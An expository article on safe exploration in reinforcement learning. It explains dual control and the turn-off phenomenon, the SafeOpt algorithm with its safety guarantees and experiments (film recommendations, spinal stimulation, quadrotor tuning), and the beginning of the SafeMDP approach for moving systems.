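# Pessimism, ergodicity and known-safe sets in safe reinforcement learning exploration

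## Caution, probing and the turn-off problem

Safe exploration is the problem of how a learning agent can find out which actions are dangerous without taking them. It arises in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by acting and observing the result. A program controlling a real helicopter or chemical plant cannot fail repeatedly and start over, as it could in a simulator, yet often the only direct way to measure how dangerous an action is would be to take it.

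Some proposed rules for safe exploration let an agent act only where earlier measurements certify safety, or only where it can get back. Others keep its expected harm within a budget, or have it assume the worst and ask for help. All of these rules restrict the agent because it is uncertain, so it gathers less of the data that would reduce its uncertainty. Control engineers encountered this problem in the 1960s, in a setting simple enough that three formulas describe the whole mechanism.

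### Beliefs and bounds

The standard model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a probability for each next state given the present state and action, and a reward or cost at every step. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

If the agent knew the probabilities, it could compute the best policy. A learning agent does not know them, so it needs a belief, which is a probability distribution over the environments it might be in. The belief before any data is the prior. Bayes' rule combines the prior with a measurement to give the posterior, which serves as the prior for the next measurement.

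Safety rules seldom use the whole belief. They use a confidence bound, an upper or lower limit that an unknown quantity respects with a stated probability. When the unknown is a function (say, the peak temperature of a reactor for each feed rate), many methods get their bounds from a Gaussian process. This is a belief over whole functions, under which the values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution and, usually, nearby inputs have similar values. After some measurements, each input z has a posterior mean μ(z), which is the best guess, and a posterior standard deviation σ(z), which is small near the measured inputs and large far from them. The bounds are

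μ(z) ± β × σ(z),

where a larger β means a safer and wider interval. Suppose that the reactor must stay below 500 degrees and that β is 2. A feed rate with mean 450 and standard deviation 10 has an upper bound of 470 and passes. Another with the same mean and a standard deviation of 40 has an upper bound of 530 and fails. The best guess is the same for both, and only ignorance rules the second one out.

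### One uncertain number

Uncertainty can also weaken an action without forbidding it. Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, show how with a system that has one state x and one input u:

x' = ax + bu + noise.

Here x' is the next state, the noise has mean zero and variance Q, and the aim is to bring the state to zero. In a shower, for example, x could be how much too cold the water is, and u a turn of the tap. The controller knows a, which determines how much of the current error persists. It has only a Gaussian belief, with mean m and variance s², about b, the effect of a turn. Each step costs x'² + Uu², where U is the weight on effort.

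The simplest policy treats the best guess m as if it were the true b. Engineers call this certainty equivalence, and it gives the action

u = −amx/(U + m²).

The push does not depend on the variance s², so it is the same whether m is estimated from one reading or a thousand. When m is a poor guess, the push often overshoots by a large amount.

A more careful controller averages the cost over its belief about b. The expected cost of the step is then

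(ax + mu)² + s²u² + Uu² + Q,

and the term s²u² is what certainty equivalence leaves out. With b uncertain, every push adds a random error whose variance grows with the square of the push. Note that s² sits exactly where U sits, so uncertainty works like a surcharge on effort. Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives the cautious action

u = −amx/(U + s² + m²).

Caution, here and in what follows, means acting less strongly, or on fewer options, because the model is uncertain.

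The controller also learns from each step. Once it has seen x', its variance for b becomes

s²Q/(u²s² + Q).

The formula is easier to read in terms of inverse variance, where 1/(new variance) = 1/(old variance) + u²/Q. Each push adds information in proportion to its square, so halving the push quarters the information gained, and not pushing at all adds no information.

The last two formulas together create a problematic loop in which a large s² makes the action weak, a weak action yields little data, and so s² stays large. Engineers call this the turn-off phenomenon.

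### Why one step never probes and two steps do

The cautious action is exactly optimal for a controller with one step left, because no later decision will use the information from the last measurement. The new variance does not appear in the expected cost above, so nothing in that cost rewards a stronger control input.

With two steps left it does appear. Write m' and s'² for the mean and variance after the first step. The best second action then leaves an expected squared state, plus effort, of

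a²x'² × (U + s'²)/(U + s'² + m'²) + Q.

If b is still mostly unknown, the fraction is close to 1 and the second action cancels almost none of the error. If the first action has given a precise estimate of b and the penalty on effort is small, the fraction is close to 0 and the second action cancels nearly all of the error. The first action controls s'², so it now has value beyond its immediate effect.

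Probing means choosing an action partly to learn from it, at the expense of a worse immediate result. Dual control weighs both an action's immediate effect and the information it provides for later decisions. A dual controller is still cautious, because every push still incurs the penalty s²u².

Even for this toy system, the two-step optimum has no closed form. The second action is a ratio of polynomials in quantities that are unknown until after the first step, and averages over such ratios have no exact formula. Klenske and Hennig therefore computed the expected cost by sampling. The minima lay on either side of zero, because a push in the wrong direction gives as much information about b as an equal push in the right one.

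The following example is calculated from the formulas above, not taken from an experiment. Let a = 1, x = 1, m = 0.5, U = 0, Q = 1 and s² = 25. The controller's belief about b then has a standard deviation of 5, and under that belief the probability that b is positive is only 54 per cent.

| Rule | Action | Expected squared state after the step | Variance after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0 | 2.00 | 25 |
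| Cautious | −0.02 | 1.99 | 24.76 |
| Two-step optimum | about −0.10 | 2.15 | about 20 |
| Certainty equivalence | −2 | 101 | 0.25 |

Certainty equivalence learns b almost completely in one step but incurs a very large loss in doing so. The cautious controller barely differs from one that does nothing. The two-step planner applies an input about five times as large as the cautious controller's. This raises the expected squared state slightly at the first step, from 1.99 to 2.15, but lowers it from 2.97 to 2.64 at the second. The total over both steps falls by only about 3 per cent, so turn-off does little harm at this horizon. With a longer horizon, a probe can improve more decisions.

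### Drift, and the case of no idea at all

If x and m stay fixed at the values above, one step of the cautious controller never lowers the variance s² by more than 0.25, however large s² is. The general bound is (amx)²/Q. If b is constant, the controller still learns, but slowly. The variance cannot grow, because the update formula can only lower it or leave it unchanged. Starting from 25, it falls by about 0.25 per step and takes more than a hundred steps to reach 1.

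If b drifts, each step adds some variance to the belief. With a drift of 0.1 per step, the variance still settles, at about 0.57 just before each measurement. With a drift of 0.3, each step adds more uncertainty than the controller can ever remove, so the variance grows without limit and the action shrinks towards zero.

This too is an illustration, and holding x fixed makes the outcome look more permanent than it would be in a real run, where x wanders if the controller neglects it. Once x is far from zero, the ceiling (amx)²/Q is higher, so the controller pushes harder and learns something again. Engineers call these sudden large excursions after a quiet spell "bursts".

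With a constant b, learning can still stop completely if m is exactly zero. The belief then gives no indication of which way to push, so the cautious action is zero and the next belief is the same as the last. *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information* (Bar-Shalom and Tse, 1976) simulated this case in a two-step problem with a constant disturbance of 3.5 pushing the state away from its target. The belief about b had mean 0 and variance 0.5. Certainty equivalence, a cautious rule that ignored later measurements, and two published "learning" algorithms all chose a first action of exactly 0, with an average loss of 24.10 over 10,000 runs. The best first action was 1.67, with a loss of 17.60. Calculating from the paper's parameters, the probe added about 1 to the loss in the first period and reduced it by about 7.5 in the second.

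They also ran six cases with a nonzero mean, and the cautious rule came within 5 per cent of the optimum in all of them. The rule called for action anyway in these cases, and that action happened to produce useful information. Turn-off therefore causes a serious loss in some problems and a negligible one in others, depending largely on whether ordinary action is informative.

### From Feldbaum to the helicopter

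The Soviet engineer A. A. Feldbaum introduced dual control in 1960 and 1961. *Reinforcement Twinning with Twin-Guided Bayesian Policy Search and Replay-Driven Identification* (Mendez, Schena and colleagues, 2026) summarizes his insight: an optimal decision may sacrifice immediate performance for information that improves later decisions. The trade-off between exploration and exploitation in reinforcement learning is closely related. But many exploration methods just add a bonus for uncertain options, while dual control values a probing action by its effect on later decisions.

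Masanao Aoki showed in 1967 that optimal dual control is practically unsolvable in most cases. In 1971 Björn Wittenmark wrote a report on the failure of the cautious controller, *On the Turn Off Phenomenon in Adaptive Control*.

*State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) recounts Bar-Shalom and Tse's theorem on when caution and probing are unnecessary. For systems with linear dynamics and quadratic cost, certainty equivalence holds if and only if the control does not affect the covariance of the estimate. An unknown b violates this condition because the formula for the new variance includes u.

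Around 1970 the control theorist W. M. Wonham argued that accounting for randomness brings only marginal gains unless the disturbances are very large, and that the system is then useless anyway. Bar-Shalom answered in a 1981 paper, which he reprinted in *Stochastic Adaptive Control and Estimation Enhancement* (1985), his final report to the US Air Force. He split the expected cost into a deterministic part, a part due to uncertainty the controller cannot reduce (caution), and a part due to uncertainty it can reduce (probing). Results from two models of the US economy partly supported Wonham. Caution dominated one, the other was close to deterministic, and probing was negligible in both.

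A missile-guidance problem with six unknown parameters gave a different result. The probing part made up about 80 per cent of the cost, and a dual controller did around 85 per cent better than certainty equivalence, though over only 20 runs. This happened because the cost counted the miss only at the end of the flight and penalized steering lightly, so the controller could experiment along the way with little penalty.

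The best-documented cases of turn-off come from work on controlling helicopter vibration. A helicopter's rotor shakes the fuselage, and small, rapid changes in blade pitch can cancel much of the shaking if the controller knows how its inputs affect the vibration. *Dual control and prevention of the turn-off phenomenon* (Mookerjee, Bar-Shalom and Molusis, 1985) simulated a simplified linear model of this relation, with several inputs and outputs and constant but unknown parameters. In many instances the cautious controller turned off. The dual controller avoided both turn-off and bursts, and statistical tests favoured it over the cautious and certainty-equivalence controllers. *Dual adaptive control* (Mookerjee, 1988), a NASA report on the same model, adds that the cautious controller's parameter estimates converged slowly.

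A smaller study by the same three engineers, a 1984 conference paper also included in Bar-Shalom's report, provides numbers. The system was x' = 1 + bu, so a controller that does nothing incurs a cost of about 1 per step. The first guess for b was 0.05, with a variance of 1. The engineers ran each controller 100 times for 40 steps and averaged the cost per step. One of the two dual controllers used a first-order approximation to the cost of the following step, and the other used a finer, second-order approximation.

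| Gain b | Measurement noise variance | Cautious | First-order dual | Second-order dual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting | 0.01 | 0.475 | 0.469 | 0.458 |
| Drifting | 0.1 | 0.623 | 0.608 | 0.514 |
| Constant | 0.01 | 0.109 | 0.087 | 0.069 |
| Constant | 0.1 | 0.359 | 0.250 | 0.142 |

Probing helps in every case, and most when b is constant and the measurements are noisy, where the better dual controller cuts the cost by 60 per cent. This fits poorly with the usual advice. Ritschel (2026), in *Stochastic Adaptive Control*, a lecture course at the Technical University of Denmark, recommends the cautious controller for constant or nearly constant parameters and calls it unsuitable for time-varying systems.

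Both are probably right, but about different things. With a constant b, the runaway uncertainty that the lecture warns about cannot occur, but a controller that takes dozens of steps to learn b performs worse throughout those steps. If b drifts, the information gained from a probe soon becomes outdated. The drift in this study was also mild. At each step b lost a tenth of its value before receiving a random shock, which keeps the variance bounded even if the controller learns nothing.

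The engineers thought the average gains were modest at these noise levels. They gave more weight to the individual runs in which the cautious controller behaved unacceptably. The people who compared the controllers had also designed the winning one, and all the results come from simulation.

Aoki's conclusion about exact solutions no longer holds in every case. Rantzer (2025), in *On Minimax Optimal Dual Control for Fully Actuated Systems*, derives an explicit optimal dual controller for a class of linear systems. He replaces the average over a belief with the worst case over disturbances and model parameters.

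In another worst-case problem, the optimal amount of probing is zero. *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal* (2026) treats a scalar system with an unknown parameter a and a disturbance that never exceeds 1, where the goal is to keep the largest deviation small. The controller can't learn anything about a while the system is at rest. A probe of size η has to move the state first, and the uncertainty about a, of size Δ, then multiplies that displacement one step before the controller gets any information. The probe raises the worst-case peak by at least ηΔ, so every optimal controller stays passive until a disturbance moves the state. Whether a controller should probe depends on its objective as well as its uncertainty.

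### Ways of keeping the data coming

Engineers can't compute the exact optimum for most systems, so they usually start from the cautious controller and modify it. They do this because, according to *Turn-off Reduction for the Cautious Regulator* (Sternby, 1978), the cautious controller is easy to derive and seems to work well in many cases, apart from the possibility of turn-off. Ritschel describes the main modifications and gives their formulas.

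The crudest remedy is a minimum input. When the cautious action is smaller in magnitude than some floor, the controller applies the floor with the same sign. In the example above, with a drift of 0.3, a floor of 0.2 makes the variance settle at about 2.9, whereas without the floor it would grow forever. As Ritschel points out, the floor does not stop the cautious formula's output from shrinking toward zero, and only adds a disturbance when it does. The controller also needs a rule for choosing the sign when m = 0, because the cautious action then has none.

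A similar method adds a perturbation to the cautious action, either continuously or at chosen moments. The perturbation may be a signal that switches between two levels in a random-looking pattern, or one that an engineer has designed to make the system's response informative. Like the floor, it worsens control performance even when the controller has little left to learn, unless someone arranges for it to stop.

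A cap on uncertainty instead requires the controller to pick an action that brings the next variance under a limit, such as a fixed fraction of the present variance whenever that exceeds m². In the example, halving a variance of 25 takes a push of 0.2, ten times the cautious one. The requirement relaxes automatically as the variance falls.

The last patch adds a reward for information to the loss. The controller minimises the expected cost of the next step plus a weight ρ times a measure of the uncertainty that will remain. Wittenmark (2002) notes in *Adaptive dual control* that such a term must depend on the action under consideration and reflect the quality of the estimates. In the example, if the measure is the next variance, a weight of about 0.05 reproduces the two-step planner's push of −0.10. However, someone has to choose that weight, because the method does not supply it.

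Another version gives a single formula whose denominator, for this system, is m² − ρs², where ρ is a weight. Setting ρ to −1 gives the cautious controller, 0 gives certainty equivalence, and a positive value gives active learning. With m = 0.5 and s² = 25, the denominator reaches zero at ρ = 0.01, so the formula fails when uncertainty is large, which is when it would be most useful.

Klenske and Hennig approximate the value of information directly. They revive a 1973 method that plans a trajectory as if the best guess were true, then expands the cost around that trajectory to second order, including the effect of later measurements. A numerical search then finds the present action with the lowest total cost. This is more principled than using a hand-picked weight but takes far more computation.

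None of these devices checks whether a probe is safe. A push of 0.2 raises the expected cost a little, and if the cost function fairly represents what matters, no further check is needed. A hard limit on x' would forbid some pushes outright, whatever their expected cost. Some recent work combines such limits with active exploration. *A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (2025), for example, requires the controller to reduce its uncertainty about the parameters while keeping the state in a safe set and the cost within a budget.

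### Three tests

The scalar system suggests three tests for any method of safe exploration. The first is whether its actions get smaller as uncertainty grows. The cautious controller passes by construction, but certainty equivalence fails because its formula does not include s².

The two-step planner seeks information for later use. A controller with a minimum input is a borderline case, because it produces data without calculating their value. Accidental learning does not count as seeking information, however much of it there is, because it stops when the accidents stop.

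The test for turn-off proper is whether a lack of data can cause a further lack of data. For this to happen, uncertainty must weaken the action, the weakened action must be less informative, and nothing else may restore the flow of data. It also matters whether the loop only slows learning, as when b is constant, or lets uncertainty grow, as when b drifts quickly.

A controller that is inactive has not necessarily turned off. In a simulation in *Minimax optimal dual control* (2026), an optimal controller of an unstable system does nothing for the first three steps, because exploration is not worthwhile in that region of the state space. It then randomises its input on the fourth step only and quickly learns the unknown parameters.

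## Testing only what is already certified safe

When a single bad trial is unacceptable, every trial has to pass a safety check before anyone runs it. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a patient with a spinal cord injury. Physicians can stimulate the cord through implanted electrodes in many possible patterns, and they know that a few of these are tolerable. Some of the others might work better and some might cause severe pain, but the physicians can't be sure which without trying them. Most exploration methods are unsuitable here because they accept a few bad results in return for information.

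Exploration is possible because similar patterns tend to have similar effects. The physicians can start with a tolerable pattern, measure the response, and move to a slightly different one if the measurements leave enough margin. Each step gives them evidence about patterns a little further from the first. Sui and colleagues turned this procedure into an algorithm called SafeOpt, which tests only options that it has already certified as safe.

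SafeOpt assumes that the setting tried in one trial doesn't affect the conditions of the next, so there are no states to get stuck in. This restriction makes the algorithm simpler and its guarantees stronger than exploration in a Markov decision process allows.

### What SafeOpt needs at the start

The options form a finite set. Each option x has an unknown value f(x), which a trial measures with some noise, and x is safe if f(x) is at least a threshold h. The original algorithm also tries to maximise f, so an unsafe option is one that scores too low on the objective itself.

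The user also supplies a Gaussian process model of f and a Lipschitz constant L, such that the values of f at two options a distance d apart differ by at most L × d. Finally, the user supplies a seed set of options known to be safe before learning starts. SafeOpt needs this set because the model alone is usually not enough to establish that any option is safe. Before any data arrive, a typical model has the same mean everywhere and wide intervals around it, so every lower bound is below the threshold.

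### One round of the algorithm

SafeOpt begins each round by updating every option's confidence interval. It takes the interval μ(x) ± β × σ(x) from the Gaussian process and keeps only the part that also lies inside the previous round's interval. An option's lower bound ℓ(x) therefore never falls and its upper bound u(x) never rises, so an unlucky measurement cannot cancel an earlier certificate. The initial interval runs from h upwards for a seed and covers the whole number line for every other option.

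SafeOpt then enlarges the safe set. It certifies an option x' if some option x that is already in the set satisfies

ℓ(x) − L × d(x, x') ≥ h,

where d(x, x') is the distance between them. The rule is pessimistic twice over. It takes the lowest value of x that the data still allow, and then assumes that f falls as steeply as L permits all the way to x'.

The next step looks for expanders, the safe options whose measurement could certify further options. A safe option x is an expander if some uncertified x' satisfies

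u(x) − L × d(x, x') ≥ h.

This is the same inequality with the upper bound in place of the lower one. It holds if x' would pass were x as good as the data still allow. Using the pessimistic lower bound here would add no new options, since any option that passes on it is already in the safe set.

SafeOpt also lists the potential maximisers, which are the safe options whose upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound in the safe set. If the intervals are correct, every other safe option is worse than some option in that set. SafeOpt then tries whichever expander or potential maximiser has the widest interval and updates the Gaussian process with the result.

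This example uses invented numbers to show how the rules interact. The threshold is 0, L is 1, and SafeOpt has certified four options on a line. A fifth option, E, lies at position 4 and is still uncertified.

| Option | Position | Interval | Width | Expander | Potential maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.5 to 2.9 | 1.4 | no | yes |
| B | 1 | 2.0 to 2.4 | 0.4 | no | yes |
| C | 2 | 1.2 to 1.8 | 0.6 | no | no |
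| D | 3 | 0.3 to 1.5 | 1.2 | yes | no |

D's lower bound of 0.3 can certify options up to 0.3 away, which is not enough to reach E, but a value at its upper bound of 1.5 would be enough. D can't be the best option, so the only reason to measure it is that the result might certify E as safe. SafeOpt measures A next, because A has the widest interval in the two groups, and moves to D once A's interval is narrower than D's, which is 1.2 wide. It doesn't measure C for now, although C's interval is wider than B's.

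### Why the best option may be out of reach

Suppose that measurements could determine the value of every option in a set S to within ε. The pessimistic rule would then certify every x' for which some x in S satisfies

f(x) − ε − L × d(x, x') ≥ h.

Measuring the new options to the same accuracy certifies more, and this repeats until a round adds none. Starting from the seeds, this process produces the reachable set. SafeOpt aims for the best option in this set, which may be much worse than the best option overall, for instance if a band of unsafe options separates the two.

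No method that has to stay safe can guarantee more from the same information. For any option outside the reachable set, there is a second function, no steeper than L allows, that differs from the true one by at most ε on every reachable option but falls below the threshold at the option in question. Measurements accurate only to within ε can't distinguish the two functions, so a method that would try the option under the true function would also try it under the second, where it is unsafe. A method that has to stay safe therefore can't try it in either case.

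The argument assumes that the method has no information about untried options beyond the Lipschitz constant. A Gaussian process provides more, because it specifies how strongly values at different inputs are correlated. Sui and colleagues describe a variant that also certifies an option when its own lower bound is above the threshold. This variant expands the safe set more aggressively and depends less on the choice of L, but has a worse theoretical bound on how long it takes.

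### The theorem

SafeOpt's guarantee depends on four assumptions. There must be at least one seed, and every seed must be safe. The function f must never be steeper than L. The noise must average zero regardless of what happened before, and must never exceed a known size. The user must also have a norm bound B, an assumed limit on how irregular f is.

This norm comes from the kernel, the part of a Gaussian process that specifies how the values at two inputs vary together. The norm is small for functions that are as smooth as the kernel implies and large for functions that vary faster. SafeOpt needs a number for B, and *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) points out that there is no clear way to derive one in practice.

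Given B, the theorem uses a multiplier β that grows with the number of rounds t:

β² = 2B + 300 γ log³(t/δ).

(The original paper writes β for this square, and multiplies σ by its root.) Here δ is the probability of failure that the user will accept, and γ is the most information about f that any t measurements could provide. With this β, both of the following hold with probability at least 1 − δ:

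- every option that SafeOpt tests, in every round, is safe;
- from some round t* onwards, the option with the highest lower bound is within ε of the best option in the reachable set.

The δ covers the whole run, however long, and not each trial separately. The round t* is the first one that satisfies

t*/(β²γ) ≥ C(N + 1)/ε²,

where N is the number of options that would be reachable with perfect measurements and C is a constant that depends on the noise. Halving ε therefore at least quadruples the number of rounds in the guarantee.

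With probability 1 − δ, all the intervals contain the true values in all rounds. If they do, and the rule adds x' based on a point x already in the safe set, then f(x') is at least f(x) − L × d(x, x'), which is at least ℓ(x) − L × d(x, x'), which the rule requires to be at least h. So every point added is safe, and because the first safe set contains only seeds, which are known to be safe, all later sets contain only safe points too.

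Convergence is harder to prove. While the safe set isn't growing, no new expanders or potential maximisers can appear, because upper bounds only fall and lower bounds only rise. SafeOpt keeps measuring the option with the widest interval in this shrinking group, so after enough rounds every interval in the group is narrower than ε. If some option in the reachable set still lacked a certificate, there would be a safe option x whose true value is high enough to certify a new option with ε to spare. That x would be an expander, so its interval would be narrower than ε and its lower bound would be high enough to certify the new option. The safe set must therefore grow again unless it already contains everything reachable, and it can grow only finitely many times because the set of options is finite. The potential maximisers' intervals also become narrower than ε, so the option with the highest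 lower bound is nearly the best one.

### What one certificate costs

A small calculation, not in the paper, shows how much these bounds matter. Suppose the seed's true value is 1 and the threshold is 0. The nearest other option is 0.5 away and L is 1, so its value is at least 0.5 and it is certainly safe. SafeOpt, however, has to estimate the seed's value, starting from a prior with mean 0 and variance 1 and using measurements that each have a noise variance of 1.

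After n measurements that happen to average exactly 1, the posterior mean is n/(n + 1) and the standard deviation is 1/√(n + 1). SafeOpt certifies the neighbour once

n/(n + 1) − β/√(n + 1) ≥ 0.5.

This takes 19 measurements with β = 2 and 403 with β = 10. The number rises roughly with the square of β, and it rises steeply as the margin shrinks. If the neighbour were 0.9 away instead of 0.5, β = 2 would require 419 measurements.

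With L = 2, no number of measurements is enough to certify the neighbour. The seed's lower bound would have to reach the seed's true value of 1, which it approaches but never reaches. The neighbour is still safe, since even the steepest permitted fall would leave it at exactly 0. The seed's upper bound stays above 1, so the seed always remains an expander and SafeOpt can keep measuring it indefinitely. This is the simplest form of stall, in which the agent's estimates keep improving but the safe set stops growing while a safe option remains outside it.

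The values 2 and 10 are illustrative. With the theorem's own formula, and with B = 1 and δ = 0.05, the original example needs about 110 million measurements, even if γ counts only the information available from the seed itself. Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018), in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, use a much tighter formula from later work on Gaussian processes:

β = B + s√(2(γ + 1 + log(1/δ))),

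where s is the size of the noise. On the same assumptions it brings the number down to 85. The algorithm and the world are identical in the two cases, and so is the promised level of safety. A better proof of the bound makes the difference. The assumption about noise has also become weaker over time. The later formula covers any noise whose tails are as thin as a Gaussian's, and *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) derives intervals for a still wider range.

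### Tests on simulated and recorded data

The first experiment met the theorem's assumptions almost by construction. Sui and colleagues drew 100 random functions from a Gaussian process on a grid of 50 by 50 options and estimated L from the gradients of sampled functions. They ran each algorithm for 100 rounds from each of 100 random safe seeds per function. SafeOpt very rarely measured an option below the threshold. They compared it with GP-UCB, a standard method that always picks the option with the highest upper bound and ignores the threshold. GP-UCB measured a number of unsafe options, but on average it also found a better option than the best one in the reachable set, so staying safe meant missing better options even when the assumptions held.

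A third method, SAFE-UCB, picks the point with the highest upper bound within the certified set. It was about as safe as SafeOpt but sometimes got stuck at a local optimum.

The second test used a public dataset of film ratings, with 943 people and 1,682 films. Each option was a film, f was the rating a particular person would give it, and the threshold was the average of all ratings. The researchers described each film with 20 numbers, computed from the ratings of a separate group of users, so that the model could treat some films as similar. For one user, SafeOpt started from *Return of the Jedi*, which the user had given the top mark of 5. It then recommended *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, all of which the user had rated above the threshold. GP-UCB's fourth recommendation, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, fell below it. Over 300 rounds per user, SafeOpt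 very rarely made unsafe recommendations.

The third test concerned spinal stimulation in rats with spinal cord injuries. Four coordinates described each electrode configuration, and f was the muscle activity it triggered in the lower limbs. Sui and colleagues fitted the kernel to 351 recorded stimulations of 126 configurations. GP-UCB soon chose a configuration below the threshold, while SafeOpt explored a large part of the reachable set safely.

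Both tests replay recorded data, so no viewer or animal actually received the recommendations or stimulations that SafeOpt chose. In the film test, SafeOpt could also choose only films that the user had already rated. People mostly watch films they expect to like, so the dataset probably contains fewer terrible options than a real catalogue.

In 2018, Sui and colleagues introduced StageOpt, a variant that uses its first trials only to expand the safe set and its later ones only to find the best option inside it. They tested it on a tetraplegic patient, who completed 564 gripping trials with a 32-channel electrode over ten weeks. StageOpt chose no unsafe electrode pattern. The physicians were confident that it had reached the whole safe region after 300 to 400 trials, and after about 400 its patterns clearly outperformed the best one the physicians had found.

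The safety record is impressive for a setting in which mistakes hurt the patient. The evidence of effectiveness is weaker, because there was only one patient and the model didn't allow for changes in the patient's condition. Ten weeks of gripping practice may well have improved the patient's grip, which would make the later patterns look better than they were.

### Tuning a flying robot

SafeOpt's best-known physical tests used a quadrotor, a small helicopter with four rotors. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) were the first to apply it to a real robot, in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*. Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026) credit this work with introducing safe optimisation of this kind to control and robotics, in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*.

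Each option here was a pair of gains, which set how strongly the controller reacts to position errors and to speed. In each trial the quadrotor had to move one metre sideways within five seconds, and f combined its tracking errors with its control effort. The researchers chose 10,000 possible pairs, deliberately including some that were certain to cause a crash, and started from one that gave stable but poor flight.

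They set the threshold slightly below the performance of this starting pair. If the two had been equal, the pair would have had no margin and SafeOpt could not have certified any of its neighbours. Anyone who uses this method has to accept results somewhat worse than those they already have.

They also simplified the algorithm by dropping the Lipschitz constant, which is hard to choose for a real machine. Instead, they certified a pair of gains whenever its own lower bound was above the threshold, with β fixed at 2. To find expanders, the program counted how many new pairs would pass if a trial returned exactly the upper bound.

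The quadrotor's performance never fell below the threshold in 30 trials, and the final controller made it fly quickly and smoothly. The first few trials stayed very close to the starting gains. Later trials spread out more widely to expand the safe set, and the last ones clustered around the best region. According to Berkenkamp and colleagues, an ordinary optimiser would have started with the pair of gains whose predicted performance was most uncertain, and that pair makes the quadrotor unstable.

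A fixed β of 2 does not provide the theorem's guarantee for the whole run. If an option's lower bound lies exactly at the threshold, the option still has a 2.3 per cent chance of being unsafe under the Gaussian belief. Thirty independent trials of such options would include at least one violation about half the time. Most of the actual trials were presumably further inside the safe set, but 30 trials without a violation on one machine can't establish a very low failure rate. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) reports that rules of thumb for β can produce significant violations of the bounds even in fairly benign simulations.

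### Several constraints, and one crash

A single function often can't represent both performance and safety. For example, a robot's shortest path may run close to an obstacle, so the best-performing option may also be among the most dangerous. *Bayesian optimization with safety constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2021) extends SafeOpt to SafeOpt-MC ("multiple constraints"), which allows any number of safety functions separate from the performance function being maximised.

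SafeOpt-MC measures the performance function and all the constraints in each trial, and keeps separate confidence intervals for each function. It certifies an option as safe only if the option passes the pessimistic rule for every constraint. It identifies potential maximisers from the performance function alone and expanders from the constraints. It then tests whichever of these candidates has the widest confidence interval for any of the functions.

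The theorem carries over, so with probability at least 1 − δ, every tested option satisfies every constraint, and the algorithm eventually finds a nearly optimal option in the reachable set. The guarantee requires more rounds because the intervals for all the functions must be correct at the same time. If the user drops the Lipschitz constant, as in the first quadrotor tests, the proof of safety still holds as long as β is set as in the theorem, but the proof that the algorithm explores the whole reachable set no longer applies.

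Interval widths are hard to compare across functions because one may be in degrees per second and another in metres. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest rescaling each function by its expected range. StageOpt mostly avoids the problem by separating expansion from the search for high performance.

The clearest failure in these experiments came from omitting a constraint. For a second controller, which was nonlinear, Berkenkamp and colleagues measured performance by the average distance from the desired position, and at first their only safety condition was a minimum level of this performance. The algorithm moved towards increasingly aggressive controllers, which amplify measurement noise. The quadrotor crashed badly, and the researchers aborted the run.

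The average position error gave little warning of a crash, because an aggressive controller tracks the target well until it loses control. A crash is also a sudden drop in performance, which violates the Gaussian process's assumption that performance changes gradually from one setting to the next. The earlier linear controller had been safer in this respect because its performance measure penalized control effort, so aggressive settings scored poorly well before they became dangerous.

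A quadrotor oscillates when it is close to instability, so the researchers added a limit of 0.5 radians per second on its rate of rotation to get an earlier warning. The limit was tight, since the one-metre move is difficult to perform at less than 0.4 radians per second. With the extra constraint, SafeOpt-MC stopped expanding its safe set before it reached the dangerous region. It searched for better performance through stronger damping instead, and found a somewhat faster controller that stayed within the limits.

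SafeOpt-MC can certify safety only for the quantities someone has chosen to measure. The algorithm can stop in time if danger shows up gradually in one of them, but if it appears suddenly or in an unmeasured quantity, the safe set may contain options that cause a crash.

In a further experiment, the quadrotor flew a circle of one-metre radius, initially at one metre per second. Its average deviation from the path had to stay below 0.2 metres, and the limit on rotation still applied. SafeOpt-MC tested only settings that met both constraints. The researchers then treated speed as a context, meaning a condition that someone outside the algorithm fixes before each trial. They assumed that settings perform similarly at similar speeds, so they could use data from slow flights to certify settings for slightly faster ones. This let them raise the speed to 1.8 metres per second without breaking a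 constraint. At the higher speeds the best settings were gentler, because aggressive ones became unsafe once the quadrotor began to lag behind its target.

Contexts add the requirement that each one that arises must have at least one option already known to be safe. If a context has none, Berkenkamp and colleagues propose stopping the algorithm and consulting an expert.

Most of the evidence so far comes from small problems. Stenger and colleagues reviewed 110 papers that used Bayesian optimisation, the family of methods that includes SafeOpt, to tune controllers on real hardware. The great majority tuned fewer than ten parameters. The reviewers also note that laboratory demonstrators such as quadrotors serve mainly to show that a new method works on hardware in principle.

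## Certified safe sets for systems that move

SafeOpt can judge each option separately because one trial does not affect the next. In a Markov decision process, an action changes the state, and the new state determines what the agent can do next. A car travelling at 100 kilometres per hour down a narrow alley, ten metres from a wall, has not hit anything yet, but no action can prevent the crash. A certificate for a moving system must therefore cover both the action and what happens after it.

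Between 2016 and 2018, Andreas Krause's group at ETH Zurich and its collaborators published three ways to certify safe sets for systems that move. SafeMDP searches for a safe route back on a known map. Safe model-based reinforcement learning proves that a controller brings the system back towards its target. SafeMPC always keeps an emergency plan that ends in a known safe region.

### A safe way in and a safe way out

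Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, extend SafeOpt to an agent that moves between a finite number of states. Each state has an unknown safety value, which must be at least h, and the agent has to go there to measure it. SafeMDP adds a state to the safe set if it meets three conditions:

- it passes SafeOpt's pessimistic rule, judged from a state already in the safe set;
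- a single action leads to it from the safe set;
- a path leads from it back to the safe set, through states that all pass the pessimistic rule.

To find the states with a way back, the algorithm starts from the current safe set and adds every certified state from which one action leads into it. It then adds the certified states one action further away, and continues until it finds no more.

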